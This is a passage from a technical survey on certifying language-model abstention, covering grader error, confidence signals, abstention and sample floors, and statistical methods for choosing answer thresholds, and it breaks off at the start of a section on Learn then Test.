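Many graders produce a similarity score between the answer and the reference, and the developer has to choose the score at which an answer passes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose this cut-off, β, from a small set of answers checked by hand. They use a simpler form of the identity that leaves out the right answers failed:

true errors ≤ wrong answers passed + all answers failed by the grader

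As β increases, the number of wrong answers the grader passes can only fall or stay the same, so the conformal rule from the previous section can be applied to it. The total number of grading mistakes can rise or fall, because it also includes correct answers the grader rejects. If the grader passes k wrong answers among n checked by hand, the developer picks the smallest β for which (k+1)/(n+1) is at most the allowance. Adding the allowance to the graded joint error rate gives an upper limit on the true joint error rate, on average over calibration sets.

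For TriviaQA, whose answers are short, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers and found no mistakes with either word recall at a cut-off of 0.5 or token F1 at 0.25, so the allowance was 1/101, or about one percentage point. On Temporal Sequences, a reasoning benchmark that draws many long answers, they used the same cut-offs and found 45 mistakes in 100 with F1 and 13 with recall. They switched to a language model that rated similarity from 1 to 10 given the question, and found four mistakes with a cut-off of 7. Even if all four were lenient, the allowance is 5/101, or about five points. A system with a graded joint error rate of 5% on that benchmark could therefore have a true rate of about 10%.

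Putting the question in the grader's prompt also helps when a question has several right answers. The grader can then check whether "London" and "Paris" are equally good answers to the question, instead of whether they mean the same thing.

### Correcting a language-model grader

FactForm tries to reduce the errors at their source. It accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it finds a false statement about what was asked. For other answers, it consults a short note compiled from Wikipedia. A language model writes the search queries from the question alone, so the answer being graded cannot influence the evidence. The grader then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score.

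As the earlier table shows, FactForm marked 8% of right answers wrong, compared with 20% for a language-model grader that simply judges answers right or wrong. But it also marked more wrong answers right, 7% compared with 3%. Using FactForm for certification therefore means fewer needless abstentions but a larger allowance for wrong answers marked right. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and its advantage in average error disappeared when Feng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra as the grading model.

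A statistical correction leaves the grader as it is and adjusts the numbers. Let g be the graded error rate, a the share of wrong answers that the grader fails, and b the share of right answers that it fails. Then g = a × e + b × (1 − e), where e is the true error rate, and solving for e gives

e = (g − b) / (a − b)

With a = 97%, b = 20% and g = 24%, the true error rate e is about 5%. If b were actually 18%, e would be nearly 8%. A valid method therefore has to account for uncertainty in both a and b. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them on a small set of human labels and adjusts the pass mark for a much larger set graded by a language model. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, but the paper reports a significant gap between its practical methods and an ideal one given the grader's exact error rates. The experiments cover harmful and hateful text, not question answering. To use the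 correction for abstention, a developer would need a and b among the returned answers at every threshold under consideration.

A grader can also abstain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model with low confidence in its verdict searches the web and, if its confidence is still low, flags the answer for a person. A threshold set on human-labelled examples keeps the error rate among its verdicts below a chosen level with high probability. *SCOPE* (2026) applies the same idea to graders that pick the better of two answers. A developer who calibrates with such a grader has to have a person grade the flagged answers or count them as wrong. Flagged answers are likely to be harder than average, so if the developer dropped them, the remaining calibration questions would no longer resemble the questions that users ask.

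### Code

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution is even less informative than comparing sentences, since two programs can share almost no text and behave identically. But programs can be run, so *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) uses generated tests instead of comparing text. Fuzzing runs the reference solution on many automatically varied inputs and records the outputs. Each input and its output form a test for the model's program.

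In most of Jeong and colleagues' experiments, a program counts as correct if it would pass at least 65% of all the tests the generator could produce. The grader sees only a sample of up to 150 tests, so it calculates a lower limit on the pass rate and accepts the program if that limit is at least 65%. This procedure wrongly accepts a program with a true pass rate below 65% at most 5% of the time. The wrong answers accepted by the grader, which are one term in the identity, are therefore at most 5% of returned answers, and Jeong and colleagues add five percentage points to the binomial bound.

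On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, GPT-4o got 43% wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 30% and a failure probability of 10%, the selective system returned programs for 34% of problems, and 22% of those programs were wrong. Without the five-point allowance, it answered 46% of problems but no longer reliably kept the error rate below the target. When a correct answer had to match the reference solution exactly, coverage was below 1% on all four benchmarks in the study. GPT-4o is an old model, so the coverage figures are mainly useful for comparing graders.

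The 65% standard made little difference to the error rate on APPS, even though most programmers would call a program broken if it failed a third of its tests. The error rate was 22% under this standard and 23% under the usual measure, which gives no credit for partly correct programs. A more serious limit is that the five-point allowance covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample of tests. If the test generator never produces the inputs on which a program breaks, or if the reference solution is wrong, the grader can pass faulty programs, and the bound does not account for those errors.

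## Choosing the confidence signal

A certified system also needs a confidence signal to rank the answers that the grader has marked. The signal can be a probability, a count or even an arbitrary number that the model outputs, as long as the developer decides how to compute it before looking at the calibration set. The system then computes the signal for a new question in the same way as for the calibration questions, so counting mistakes above a threshold works as before. Signals based on random sampling also qualify, because the same random procedure runs on every question.

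Everything that affects the signal's value must stay fixed, including the prompt, the model version, the number of samples and the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. A developer who changes any of these has a new signal and must calibrate again.

### Ranking decides coverage

An earlier example showed that a constant confidence of 60% can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for abstention. A badly calibrated signal can nevertheless rank answers perfectly. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong, the user accepts an error rate of 10%, and a signal gives right answers values between 0.99 and 1 and wrong answers values between 0.98 and 0.99. This signal is badly overconfident, yet the system can use it to answer two thirds of all questions by returning all the right answers and a few of the wrong ones, whereas with the constant signal it would have to abstain on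 every question.

Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means a random one. AUROC covers the whole ranking, but a strict target depends mostly on the top. Consider two rankings of ten answers, six right and four wrong:

- Signal A puts one wrong answer first, then the six right ones, then the other three wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.75.
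- Signal B puts four right answers first, then the four wrong ones, then the last two right ones. Its AUROC is 0.67.

With a target error rate of 20%, signal A allows seven answers and signal B allows five. With a target of 10%, signal B still allows four, but signal A allows none because the answer it ranks highest is wrong, which keeps its error rate at 14% or more.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the base error rate. Suppose a threshold keeps half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. About 5% of the returned answers are wrong if the model gets 20% of questions wrong, but about 44% are wrong if it gets 80% of questions wrong. Kotte found this problem on NQ Open, a set of open-domain search questions. The best signal had an average AUROC of 0.81 there, but no threshold met even a 20% error target, because the models got about 80% of the questions wrong.

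### What each signal costs

The table assumes ten extra samples for the signals that need them.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, token margin | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words or one more call |
| Probability that the answer is true | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Match count | Text only | Ten samples and ten comparisons |
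| Expected match count | Token probabilities | Ten samples and one comparison call |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simplest form | Ten samples and up to 45 comparisons |
| Probe on internal activations | The model's internal state | Almost none after training |
| Trained combination | Whatever its inputs need | The work for all its inputs |

### Signals from one answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The sequence likelihood is the product of these:

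P(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

An answer's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the question and the tokens already written, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 95% each give a likelihood of 77%, while fifty such tokens give 8%. A correct sentence can therefore rank below a one-word guess. Likelihood also drops when a fact can be worded in many ways, since the model divides its probability among them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite the dependence on length and earlier findings that likelihood becomes a poor guide to correctness in long texts.

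A common correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes most of the effect of length. But it can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. An answer with 49 tokens at 99% and a one-token name at 20% has a geometric mean of 96%, which is higher than that of an answer with all 50 tokens at 95%. The token margin, which uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, has similar weaknesses.

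These signals work best when the output has a rigid format. Kotte compared six signals on open-weight models, and token margin was the best for extracting data into JSON, with an AUROC of 0.82. On TriviaQA, token margin scored 0.62 and likelihood scored 0.60. On multiple-choice science questions, both scored slightly below 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any commercial interface, but models tend to use a few round values. If 40% of answers come with "95%", the system has to return all of them or none, unless it uses another signal to break the ties. The number also depends on the prompt, so a developer who changes the penalty for wrong answers announced there, as in the I-CALM experiments, has to recalibrate.

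The model can also evaluate its own answer. Gui and colleagues gave the model a question, some brainstormed answers and the proposed answer, and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The signal, often written P(true), is the probability the model assigns to "A". When they treated P(true) as the probability that the answer was correct and returned every answer scoring at least 1 − α, the error rate exceeded the target α. This rule also kept fewer of the correct answers than their certified procedure, which combined P(true) with other signals. They tested OPT-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat, which date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may evaluate their own answers more accurately.

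### Signals from repeated samples

If a model has learned the answer to a question, it will probably give the same answer each time; otherwise, its answers will probably vary. Conformal Abstention uses the match count, the number of sampled answers that agree with the main one, as its confidence signal. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues generated the main answer at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token, and ten samples at temperature 0.9. They then used the same model to compare each sample with the main answer. A fuller version compares all eleven answers with one another and returns the one with the most matches, but it needs about ten times as many comparisons.

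Expected match count replaces the ten comparisons with one. The model sees the main answer and all the samples, and states how many match. If q(i) is the probability it gives to the number i, the signal is

expected match count = Σ i × q(i)

The ordinary count can take only eleven values, so many questions tie. The expected count can fall anywhere between 0 and 10, which gives the developer a finer choice of thresholds. For example, a model that puts 70% probability on seven matches and 30% on eight gives an expected count of 7.3. Computing this value requires token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces do not provide.

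A self-consistency score depends on what counts as a match. Lee and colleagues compare each sample with the main answer, using the same lenient entailment score as their grader, and average the results, so a vague sample counts as agreement. If the main answer is "Tom Felton" and the samples are "a British actor", the score is high although the samples hardly support the name. If a question has many right answers and the comparison ignores the question, there can be no measured agreement at all, the same problem that graders have with "London" and "Paris".

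Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If a fraction p(c) of the samples falls in group c, then

semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Semantic entropy is zero when all samples mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge, so a system uses its negative as the confidence score. Suppose six of ten samples date an event to 1912, three to 1915 and one to 1921. The entropy is 0.90 whether the main answer is 1912 or 1921, but the match count is 6 for 1912 and 1 for 1921. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that entropy describes the whole distribution of answers, so it does not seem directly suited to deciding whether to return a particular one.

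The number of groups is a cruder measure, because samples that split nine to one and samples that split five to five both form two groups. The grouping method also matters. In Kotte's comparison, semantic entropy had an AUROC close to 0.5 on almost every dataset, but samples had to match exactly to share a group, so "Paris" and "Paris, France" would count as disagreement. Kotte attributes the poor result to exact matching rather than to semantic entropy itself.

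Other signals skip the grouping and use how similar each pair of samples is. One that Gui and colleagues tested adds up each answer's similarity to the others, so an answer that resembles most of them gets a high value. They measured similarity in three ways: by the share of words that two answers have in common (Jaccard similarity), by whether an entailment model finds that one answer follows from the other, and by whether it finds a contradiction.

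### Errors the model repeats

Agreement cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a false date, ten samples will repeat it, so the question will have the same match count as one the model answers correctly. Likelihood and stated confidence will probably be high too.

The guarantee still holds despite these errors, because the calibration set contains similar ones and the procedure counts them. But they limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose all ten samples match the main answer on half of all questions, and 8% of those answers are wrong. The strictest useful threshold, a match count of 10, then gives 50% coverage and an 8% error rate. The system may meet a 10% target, but it can meet a 5% target only by abstaining on every question.

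Taking more samples helps only on questions where the model sometimes gives a different answer. A higher temperature produces more disagreement, but also on questions the model gets right. The developer can instead use another signal to rank the unanimous answers. In the example, if likelihood put most of the repeated mistakes in the lower half of that group, the system could answer a quarter of all questions with far fewer errors. To catch a mistake the model makes with complete certainty, the developer needs outside information, such as a retrieved document or a different model's answer. Models trained on similar text may share a misconception, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

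### Coverage at the same target

The fairest way to compare signals is to calibrate each one to the same target and measure coverage, the share of questions answered. Lee and colleagues did this for likelihood and self-consistency. The table shows coverage for the semi-supervised version of their method.

| Questions and model | Target | Likelihood | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25% | 28% (target not certified) | 78% |
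| Natural Questions, Alpaca-7B | 25% | 16% (target not certified) | 32% |
| SQuAD, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15% | 86% | 22% |

In the top row, coverage is almost three times as high with self-consistency as with likelihood, but the real advantage on these questions is probably closer to 20 percentage points than to 50. The likelihood run never certified the 25% target, and its 28% coverage comes from a fallback threshold. Only 6% of the answers it returned were wrong, so the bound was far from the true error rate. The fully supervised version did certify the target with likelihood. Its coverage was 86% with self-consistency and averaged 75% over the two signals, which implies about 65% with likelihood.

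On questions from SQuAD, a benchmark built from Wikipedia passages, the order reverses. The model answered 86% of them using likelihood and 22% using self-consistency. With the supervised version, it answered 90% and 32%. Only 1.7% of the answers returned using self-consistency were wrong, although the target allowed 15%, so part of the low coverage may come from the bound or the threshold search instead of the ranking. Even so, a developer who had picked self-consistency because of the Natural Questions result would have left most of these questions unanswered.

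Answer length also matters. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that match counts and likelihood performed about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short. On Temporal Sequences, which has many long answers, match counts led to far fewer abstentions than likelihood at the same limit on the joint error rate.

Gui and colleagues tested more signals, one at a time, on TriviaQA and measured the share of correct answers that their batch method kept at each target. With OPT-13B, the method kept the fewest correct answers when it used P(true) or the number of groups, and the most when it used either of two signals based on word overlap between samples. The order was similar for Llama-2-13B-chat. The grader may have favoured the word-overlap signals, because it marked an answer correct if the answer shared enough words with the reference. But these signals also did best on X-ray reports,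 where the grader compared medical findings instead of words. The entailment model was slightly less useful there, possibly because the texts are longer and more complex.

Kotte's results across a grid of models and tasks also support sampling as a good default. Agreement among ten samples had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight datasets. On TriviaQA it scored 0.82, compared with 0.62 for token margin. It was weaker on multiple-choice questions, at 0.60 for science and 0.67 for the humanities. The exception to its lead was JSON extraction, where token margin, which takes less compute, scored 0.82 and agreement scored 0.73.

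No signal was best everywhere, so a developer should compare two or three on a small set of graded questions from the actual application, then choose the threshold using a different set.

### Training and combining signals

A developer with graded answers can also train a confidence signal, such as a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the question or writing the answer. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals. A probe trained on one model generally does not work on another, and it may rank answers badly on topics missing from its training questions. None of the comparisons by Lee, Gui, Kotte or Abbasi-Yadkori and their colleagues included probes.

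A trained combination takes several of the signals above as inputs. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each signal s(i) a weight w(i) and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

combined confidence = 1 / (1 + exp( −(w(1) × s(1) + … + w(K) × s(K) + b) ))

The training data must be separate from the calibration set. Suppose a flexible classifier memorises 600 graded questions, giving 1 to those the model got right and 0 to the rest. If the developer calibrates on the same questions, the system makes no mistakes above the threshold and appears to meet any reasonable target. On new questions, the classifier's values may be close to random, and the error rate could be as high as if the system answered everything. Kotte proves that the guarantee holds for any combination that the developer fixes independently of the calibration data.

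This separation leaves fewer graded answers for calibration. In their main experiments, Gui and colleagues used 20% of the graded answers to tune the similarity measures, 50% to train the combination and 30% to calibrate. With 2,000 graded answers, that split leaves 600 for calibration, which makes a Hoeffding margin 1.8 times as wide as it would be with all 2,000. A combination therefore has to improve the ranking enough to make up for the wider margin. Gui and colleagues found that using 30% to 50% of the data for training worked best, and that about 500 graded answers in total were enough for good results. The guarantee holds even if the training questions don't resemble the new ones, so a developer can train on old logs or a public benchmark and save the best data for calibration.

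A trained signal also learns the grader's systematic errors. In one of Gui and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the name of the club in the film *Cabaret*, the reference answer is "KitKat" and the model answers "Kit Kat Klub". The grader marks this wrong because the spelling differs. A signal trained on many such labels can learn to give low confidence to correct answers with unusual wording.

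Choosing among ready-made signals on the calibration set is a milder form of the same problem, since the best-scoring signal may have done well partly by luck. Lee and colleagues solve it by splitting the failure probability δ equally among three rules: a threshold on likelihood, a threshold on self-consistency, and a rule that returns an answer only if it passes both thresholds. With Hoeffding's inequality, cutting δ from 2% to a third of that would widen the margin by only about 13%. Among the rules that meet the target, the method keeps the one whose error bound is closest to it, on the assumption that this rule answers the most questions. That can be wrong, because a poor signal may come close to the target at low coverage.

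In experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the method answered 73% of the questions in Natural Questions and 85% of those in SQuAD, compared with 78% and 86% for the better signal alone. It lost one to five percentage points of coverage but avoided the much larger loss from picking the wrong signal.

There is less evidence that a combination beats the best single signal. Kotte combined signals using logistic regressions trained on separate data in 34 settings. AUROC improved in 23 of them, but the average gain across all 34 was only 0.004. The largest gain was 0.062. The largest loss was 0.154, on a small dataset where the weights fitted noise. Every setting that could be certified with a combination could also be certified with a single signal. In the two settings where a combination was certified with the most data-efficient bound, it reduced abstention by about two percentage points. The signals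 were only moderately correlated (0.31 to 0.58), which left some room for improvement. But in many settings the models' error rates were so far above the target that a slightly better ranking could not have made a difference.

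## Checking whether the target can be met

A valid procedure may fail to certify any threshold for two reasons. The model may be wrong so often that no rule can meet the target without abstaining on most questions, or the calibration set may contain too few returned answers to prove that a rule meets the target. A developer can calculate both limits before tuning.

### The abstention floor

Suppose a model gets 441 of 1,000 questions wrong and the user accepts a selective error rate of 10%. At least 90% of the returned answers must then be right, but only 559 of the model's answers are. The system can therefore return at most 559/0.9 ≈ 621 answers and must abstain on at least 379 questions, however good its confidence signal is.

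In general, let p be the coverage. Wrong answers that the system returns make up at most αp of all questions, and wrong answers that it withholds make up at most 1 − p, because it withholds nothing else. The two shares add up to the base error rate:

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Solving for p gives p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), and therefore

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This is the abstention floor when μ is above α. Otherwise, the floor is zero, and the system could meet the target by answering everything.

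The numbers in the example come from Kotte, who measured an average base error rate of 0.441 on TriviaQA for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At a 10% target, the floor is 37.9%. On NQ Open, the same models averaged 0.804, which gives a floor of 78.2%. They would answer 196 of a thousand NQ Open questions correctly, so the system could return at most 218 answers and still meet the target. A 10% limit on the joint error rate has a slightly lower floor, μ − α, or 34.1% on TriviaQA, because the system only has to withhold the wrong answers that exceed the limit.

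The grader affects the floor too. Kotte graded both question sets by exact match, which often rejects right answers. If it rejected a quarter of the right answers on TriviaQA and accepted no wrong ones, the true base error rate would be about 25% and the floor 17%.

### What the ranking adds

A system reaches the floor exactly if its confidence signal ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the TriviaQA example, it returns all 559 right answers and then 62 wrong ones, which it has to pick at random if the wrong answers share one confidence value. When the grader gives partial credit, a perfect ranking may not be enough to reach the floor. In Kotte's example, losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25. The floor is one third, but even a system with a perfect ranking has to abstain on half the questions, because few of the withheld answers are completely wrong.

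Real signals leave some right answers below the threshold. If a share t of the right answers is above it and the system is exactly at its target, then

coverage = t × (1 − μ) / (1 − α)

A signal that loses a fifth of the right answers on TriviaQA therefore cuts coverage from 62% to 50%. The loss can be much larger. Suppose the confidence values of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.82, the value Kotte measured for sample agreement on TriviaQA. At a 10% error target, only about 35% of the right answers are above the threshold, and coverage is 22%. The same calculation for NQ Open, with an AUROC of 0.81, gives coverage below 0.5%. These figures are rough because real confidence values don't follow bell curves exactly and the result depends heavily on the most confident answers.

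*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much a better signal can increase coverage for the same model and questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-7B could answer 0.9% of questions at a 10% error rate when its answers were ranked by average likelihood, and 46.3% when they were ranked by the model's own check of them. These are measured coverages without a certificate. Balaji tested seven small models on school mathematics and also found that coverage followed the signal's AUROC more closely than the model's accuracy, although seven models are too few to establish this.

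### The sample floor

Even a system that could meet the target needs enough graded answers to prove it. Suppose the developer fixes one threshold in advance, and all k calibration answers above it are right. If the true selective error rate were exactly α, this would still happen with probability (1 − α)^k. A procedure that certifies on this evidence would then issue a false certificate with the same probability, so the guarantee requires

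(1 − α)^k ≤ δ, or k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

*Learn then Test* (2021), a general framework for certifying thresholds, uses an exact binomial test for abstention. When there are no mistakes, the test reduces to the condition above. Otherwise, it computes the probability of seeing at most that many mistakes if the true error rate is α. The table gives the smallest number of returned calibration answers that can pass at δ = 10%.

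| Wrong among returned | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| 3 | 65 | 132 | 667 |

One mistake raises the number of answers needed by about 70%, and three mistakes nearly triple it. A target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many answers, but cutting δ from 10% to 1% only doubles the number.

These numbers count only returned answers, so the calibration set has to be larger. At 22% coverage, the developer needs about 100 graded questions to get 22 returned answers. At the coverage estimated above for NQ Open, the developer would need almost 5,000.

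The sample floor is only the smallest number of returned answers at which a certificate is possible. Suppose the target is 10% and the true error rate above the threshold is 5%. With 22 returned answers, the developer gets a certificate only if there are no mistakes, which has a 32% chance. With 80, the test allows up to four mistakes and the chance of a certificate is 63%. With 200, it allows up to 14 and the chance is about 92%. A threshold whose true error rate is close to 10% would need far more answers, because the two rates are harder to tell apart.

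Trying several thresholds can further increase the number of answers needed. If the developer splits δ = 10% equally among 20 thresholds, Balaji calculates that a 10% target needs 51 error-free answers, or about 195 answers if 5% of them are wrong. A 5% target needs 104 error-free answers. Four of Balaji's seven calibration sets had fewer than 104 problems, and no signal reached 0.1% coverage at that target. He also set each model's target at three quarters of its base error rate. In 15 of 21 pairs of model and signal, the standard procedure then found a threshold for at most 10% of calibration sets.

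Even with a larger calibration set, there is a limit to how low a rate can be certified. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) certifies an upper limit on how often a model's decisions disagree with those of a reference version. With 1,250 calibration inputs and δ = 10% split among 50 thresholds, the lowest rate it could certify is about 0.5%, even if the two versions never disagreed on those inputs.

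### How often certification succeeded

Kotte tested how often real systems can be certified, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (four versions of Qwen2.5, one Gemma-3 and one Ministral). The eight datasets included three for finding names in text, two for open-domain questions, two for multiple-choice questions and one for extracting data into JSON. Kotte ranked the outputs with up to six confidence signals, some of which apply only to one kind of task. This gave 179 combinations of model, dataset and signal, each tested at four targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%), for a total of 716 configurations. The calibration set was 60% of each dataset, and δ was 10%.

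Kotte compared three upper bounds on the error rate. Hoeffding's inequality was enough to certify 51 configurations (7.1%). The empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when losses vary little, certified 72 (10.1%), and a bound based on sequential betting certified 80 (11.2%). None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test questions in this run.

| Task | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
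|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Finding names | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Open-domain questions | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nearly all the successes came from JSON extraction, where the models' average loss was 3%. At targets of 5% and 10%, no other task had any certified configurations. The abstention floor explains part of this. At a 10% target, it was between 26% and 78% on the other seven datasets. But a floor of 38% on TriviaQA would still allow a model to answer 62% of questions, so imperfect ranking and limited data must account for the rest.

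In the JSON results, Hoeffding's inequality certified none of the 22 combinations at a 5% target, although some models made almost no mistakes. It needed more than the 360 calibration examples available, which give it a margin of about 6.5 percentage points even with no errors. The other two bounds certified 9 and 12 of the combinations at the same target.

Kotte's threshold search probably lowered the counts. It starts at the strictest threshold, which may return as few as 20 calibration answers, and stops at the first failure. Even if all 20 are right, none of the three bounds can certify a 20% target. A signal with finely spread values could therefore fail at the first step, however well it ranks answers. Balaji notes the same problem with a search that starts with nine answers, because nine answers can never certify a target below 23% at δ = 10%. Starting the search with at least as many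 answers as the sample floor avoids this.

Kotte's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its counts need more caution than the abstention floor, which anyone can check with the algebra above. The JSON tasks also follow templates, which Kotte says may have made them unusually easy to certify.

### What relaxing the target changed

Kotte repeated the test with looser targets. The table shows the share of combinations that the most successful bound could certify.

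| Task | 30% target | 40% target |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 16% | 28% |
| Open-domain questions | 8% | 13% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 11% | 19% |

In one certified case, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered TriviaQA questions with a target error rate of 30%. The system returned 222 of about 600 calibration answers, and 21.6% of those returned were wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper limit of 29.8% on the error rate, just inside the target. The model was wrong on about 55% of all the questions, so under the abstention floor it could have answered up to 64% of them, but the system returned answers to only 37%.

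The best bound also changed. At a 30% target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 42 of the 179 combinations, compared with 41 for betting and 35 for Bernstein.

Kotte considers such targets useful for triage, where the alternative is no guarantee. A 40% error rate is rarely acceptable for a user who acts directly on the answers. Relaxing the target also reduces abstention little when the model is wrong most of the time. Raising the target from 10% to 40% lowers the abstention floor from 38% to 7% on TriviaQA, but only from 78% to 67% on NQ Open.

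A better model lowers the floor without weakening the guarantee to the user. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the floor at a 10% target fell from 50% to 19% on TriviaQA and from 82% to 67% on NQ Open.

### A check before calibration

A developer can test whether a target is realistic with a small pilot:

1. Grade 100 to 200 answers from outside the calibration set and estimate μ. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 44 of 100 answers are wrong, the estimated abstention floor at a 10% target is 38%, but with 95% confidence the developer can only conclude that it is at least 24%.
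2. Compute the abstention floor, (μ − α)/(1 − α), and decide whether the application can tolerate that much abstention.
3. Use the pilot's risk-coverage curve to estimate coverage at about half the target error rate, which leaves room for the statistical margin. Divide the number of returned answers needed by this coverage. For example, 200 returned answers at 8% coverage require 2,500 graded questions.
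4. Compare the result with the number of questions that the developer can afford to grade.

If the abstention floor is too high, neither more labels nor a better confidence signal can help. The developer has to relax the target, improve the model or correct a grader that marks correct answers wrong. If the floor is acceptable but coverage in the pilot is low, a better confidence signal is the obvious thing to try.

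If the sample floor is the only obstacle, the developer should gather more labels. The number needed depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% base error rate and a 12% target. When the signal's AUROC was 0.76, an improved search usually found a threshold once it had about 200 graded problems, and the model could answer half of all problems once it had about 500. When the AUROC was 0.66, the model answered fewer than half even with 3,000 graded problems.

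A developer who relaxes the target should choose the new value before looking at the calibration set. Trying one target after another on the same set until one passes can raise the chance of a false certificate above δ.

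## Setting the threshold with a high-probability guarantee

Once a pilot shows that a target is achievable, the developer can use the calibration set to choose a threshold that meets it with probability at least 1 − δ. A binomial calculation can bound the error rate at one threshold, but a developer usually compares many and picks one after seeing the results.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 graded questions and sets both α and δ to 10%. At four thresholds, from strict to loose, the system returns 200, 400, 600 and 800 answers, of which 8, 24, 54 and 104 are wrong. The measured error rates are 4%, 6%, 9% and 13%.

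### Why the error rate rises and falls

As in the ten-question example, when the threshold is lowered, the measured error rate falls slightly with each right answer added and rises sharply with each wrong one. Suppose 4 of 50 returned answers are wrong, an error rate of 8%. One more right answer lowers the rate to 7.8%, while one more wrong answer raises it to 9.8%. After that wrong answer, it takes about 12 right answers in a row to bring the rate back to 8%.

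The true selective error rate can also fall as the threshold loosens. Suppose the tenth of questions on which the model is most confident includes many popular misconceptions and has a 12% error rate, while the next three tenths have a 4% error rate. Answering only the top tenth gives a selective error rate of 12%, but answering all four tenths gives 6%. No amount of calibration data would make the selective error rate monotone in the threshold, so the conformal rule for the joint error rate does not apply to it.

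Mistakes raise the measured error rate most when they are at the top of the confidence ranking. If only the most confident answer is wrong, the measured error rate is 100% with one answer returned and 50% with two, and it doesn't fall to 10% until ten are returned. That mistake also raises the minimum number of returned answers required at α = δ = 10% from 22 to 38.

### Why the measured error rate is not enough

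The obvious rule, taking the loosest threshold whose measured error rate is at most α, can give a threshold whose true error rate is above α. In the example, this rule gives the threshold with 600 answers and a measured rate of 9%. If the true rate there were 11%, the measured rate would still be 10% or lower in about 24% of calibration sets.

This rule also tends to select thresholds whose measured error rate is low by chance. Suppose the true error rate rises steadily with the number of answers and crosses 10% somewhere between 400 and 600. Just past the crossing, the measured rate is below 10% in about half of all calibration sets, and in each of those the rule selects a threshold that is too loose. Even looser thresholds can also have a measured rate below 10% by chance. The true error rate at the selected threshold therefore exceeds 10% about half the time or more, when the developer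 wanted this to happen at most one time in ten.

Even with a statistical margin at each threshold, testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes. If a developer tests 20 bad thresholds and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 88% if the tests are independent. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that, without a correction, the chance of at least one false pass approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

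### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tests by searching the sorted calibration set in halves. For a calibration set of m questions, the procedure is:

1. Sort the questions by confidence and set k to log₂ m, rounded up. For 1,000 questions, k = 10.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the current range. Count the returned answers and the mistakes among them, and compute an upper limit on the true error rate that fails with probability at most δ/k.
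3. If the upper limit is below α, continue in the looser half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the stricter half.
4. Repeat until there have been k tests, and keep the loosest threshold that passed.

Lee and colleagues use the binomial distribution to define the upper limit. It is the smallest error rate at which the probability of w or fewer mistakes among n answers is at most the allowed failure probability. With k = 10 and δ = 10%, the allowed failure probability is 1% per test. The upper limit for 24 mistakes among 400 answers is then 9.4%, so this threshold would pass if the search reached it.

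Splitting δ among ten thresholds loosens each error bound much less than splitting it among 1,000. But adding up the ten failure probabilities is simple only if the thresholds are fixed in advance. In a binary search, each threshold depends on whether the earlier ones passed, and therefore on the calibration labels. A developer who wants a proof without this complication can use one of the methods below.

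A binary search can also miss good thresholds. If a cluster of mistakes makes the middle threshold fail, the search moves to stricter thresholds and never tests looser ones, where enough additional correct answers may bring the error rate back down.

### Thresholds as hypotheses

*Learn then Test* avoids any assumption about the shape of the error curve by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis:

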